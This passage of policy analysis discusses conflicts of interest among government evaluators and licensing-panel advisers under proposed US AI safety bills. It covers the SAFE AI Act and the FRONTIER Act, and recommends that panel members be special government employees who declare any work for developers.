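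The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise strong government oversight but do not mention advisers' conflicts of interest in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Relying on government evaluators would avoid some of the problems of paid auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology also argues that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent because there are so few labs. But evaluators who spend their days inside a company may hope to work there later, so rules on future jobs would matter more.

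These questions may become urgent before any of the bills pass. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. More of the experts a regulator might want as advisers will then have a developer as a client. Existing law would fill part of the gap in the FRONTIER Act, because section 208 applies to panel members appointed as special government employees. It would not apply to members appointed as representatives, so Congress could usefully require members of the licensing panels to be special government employees and to declare any work for a developer or a verification organisation.
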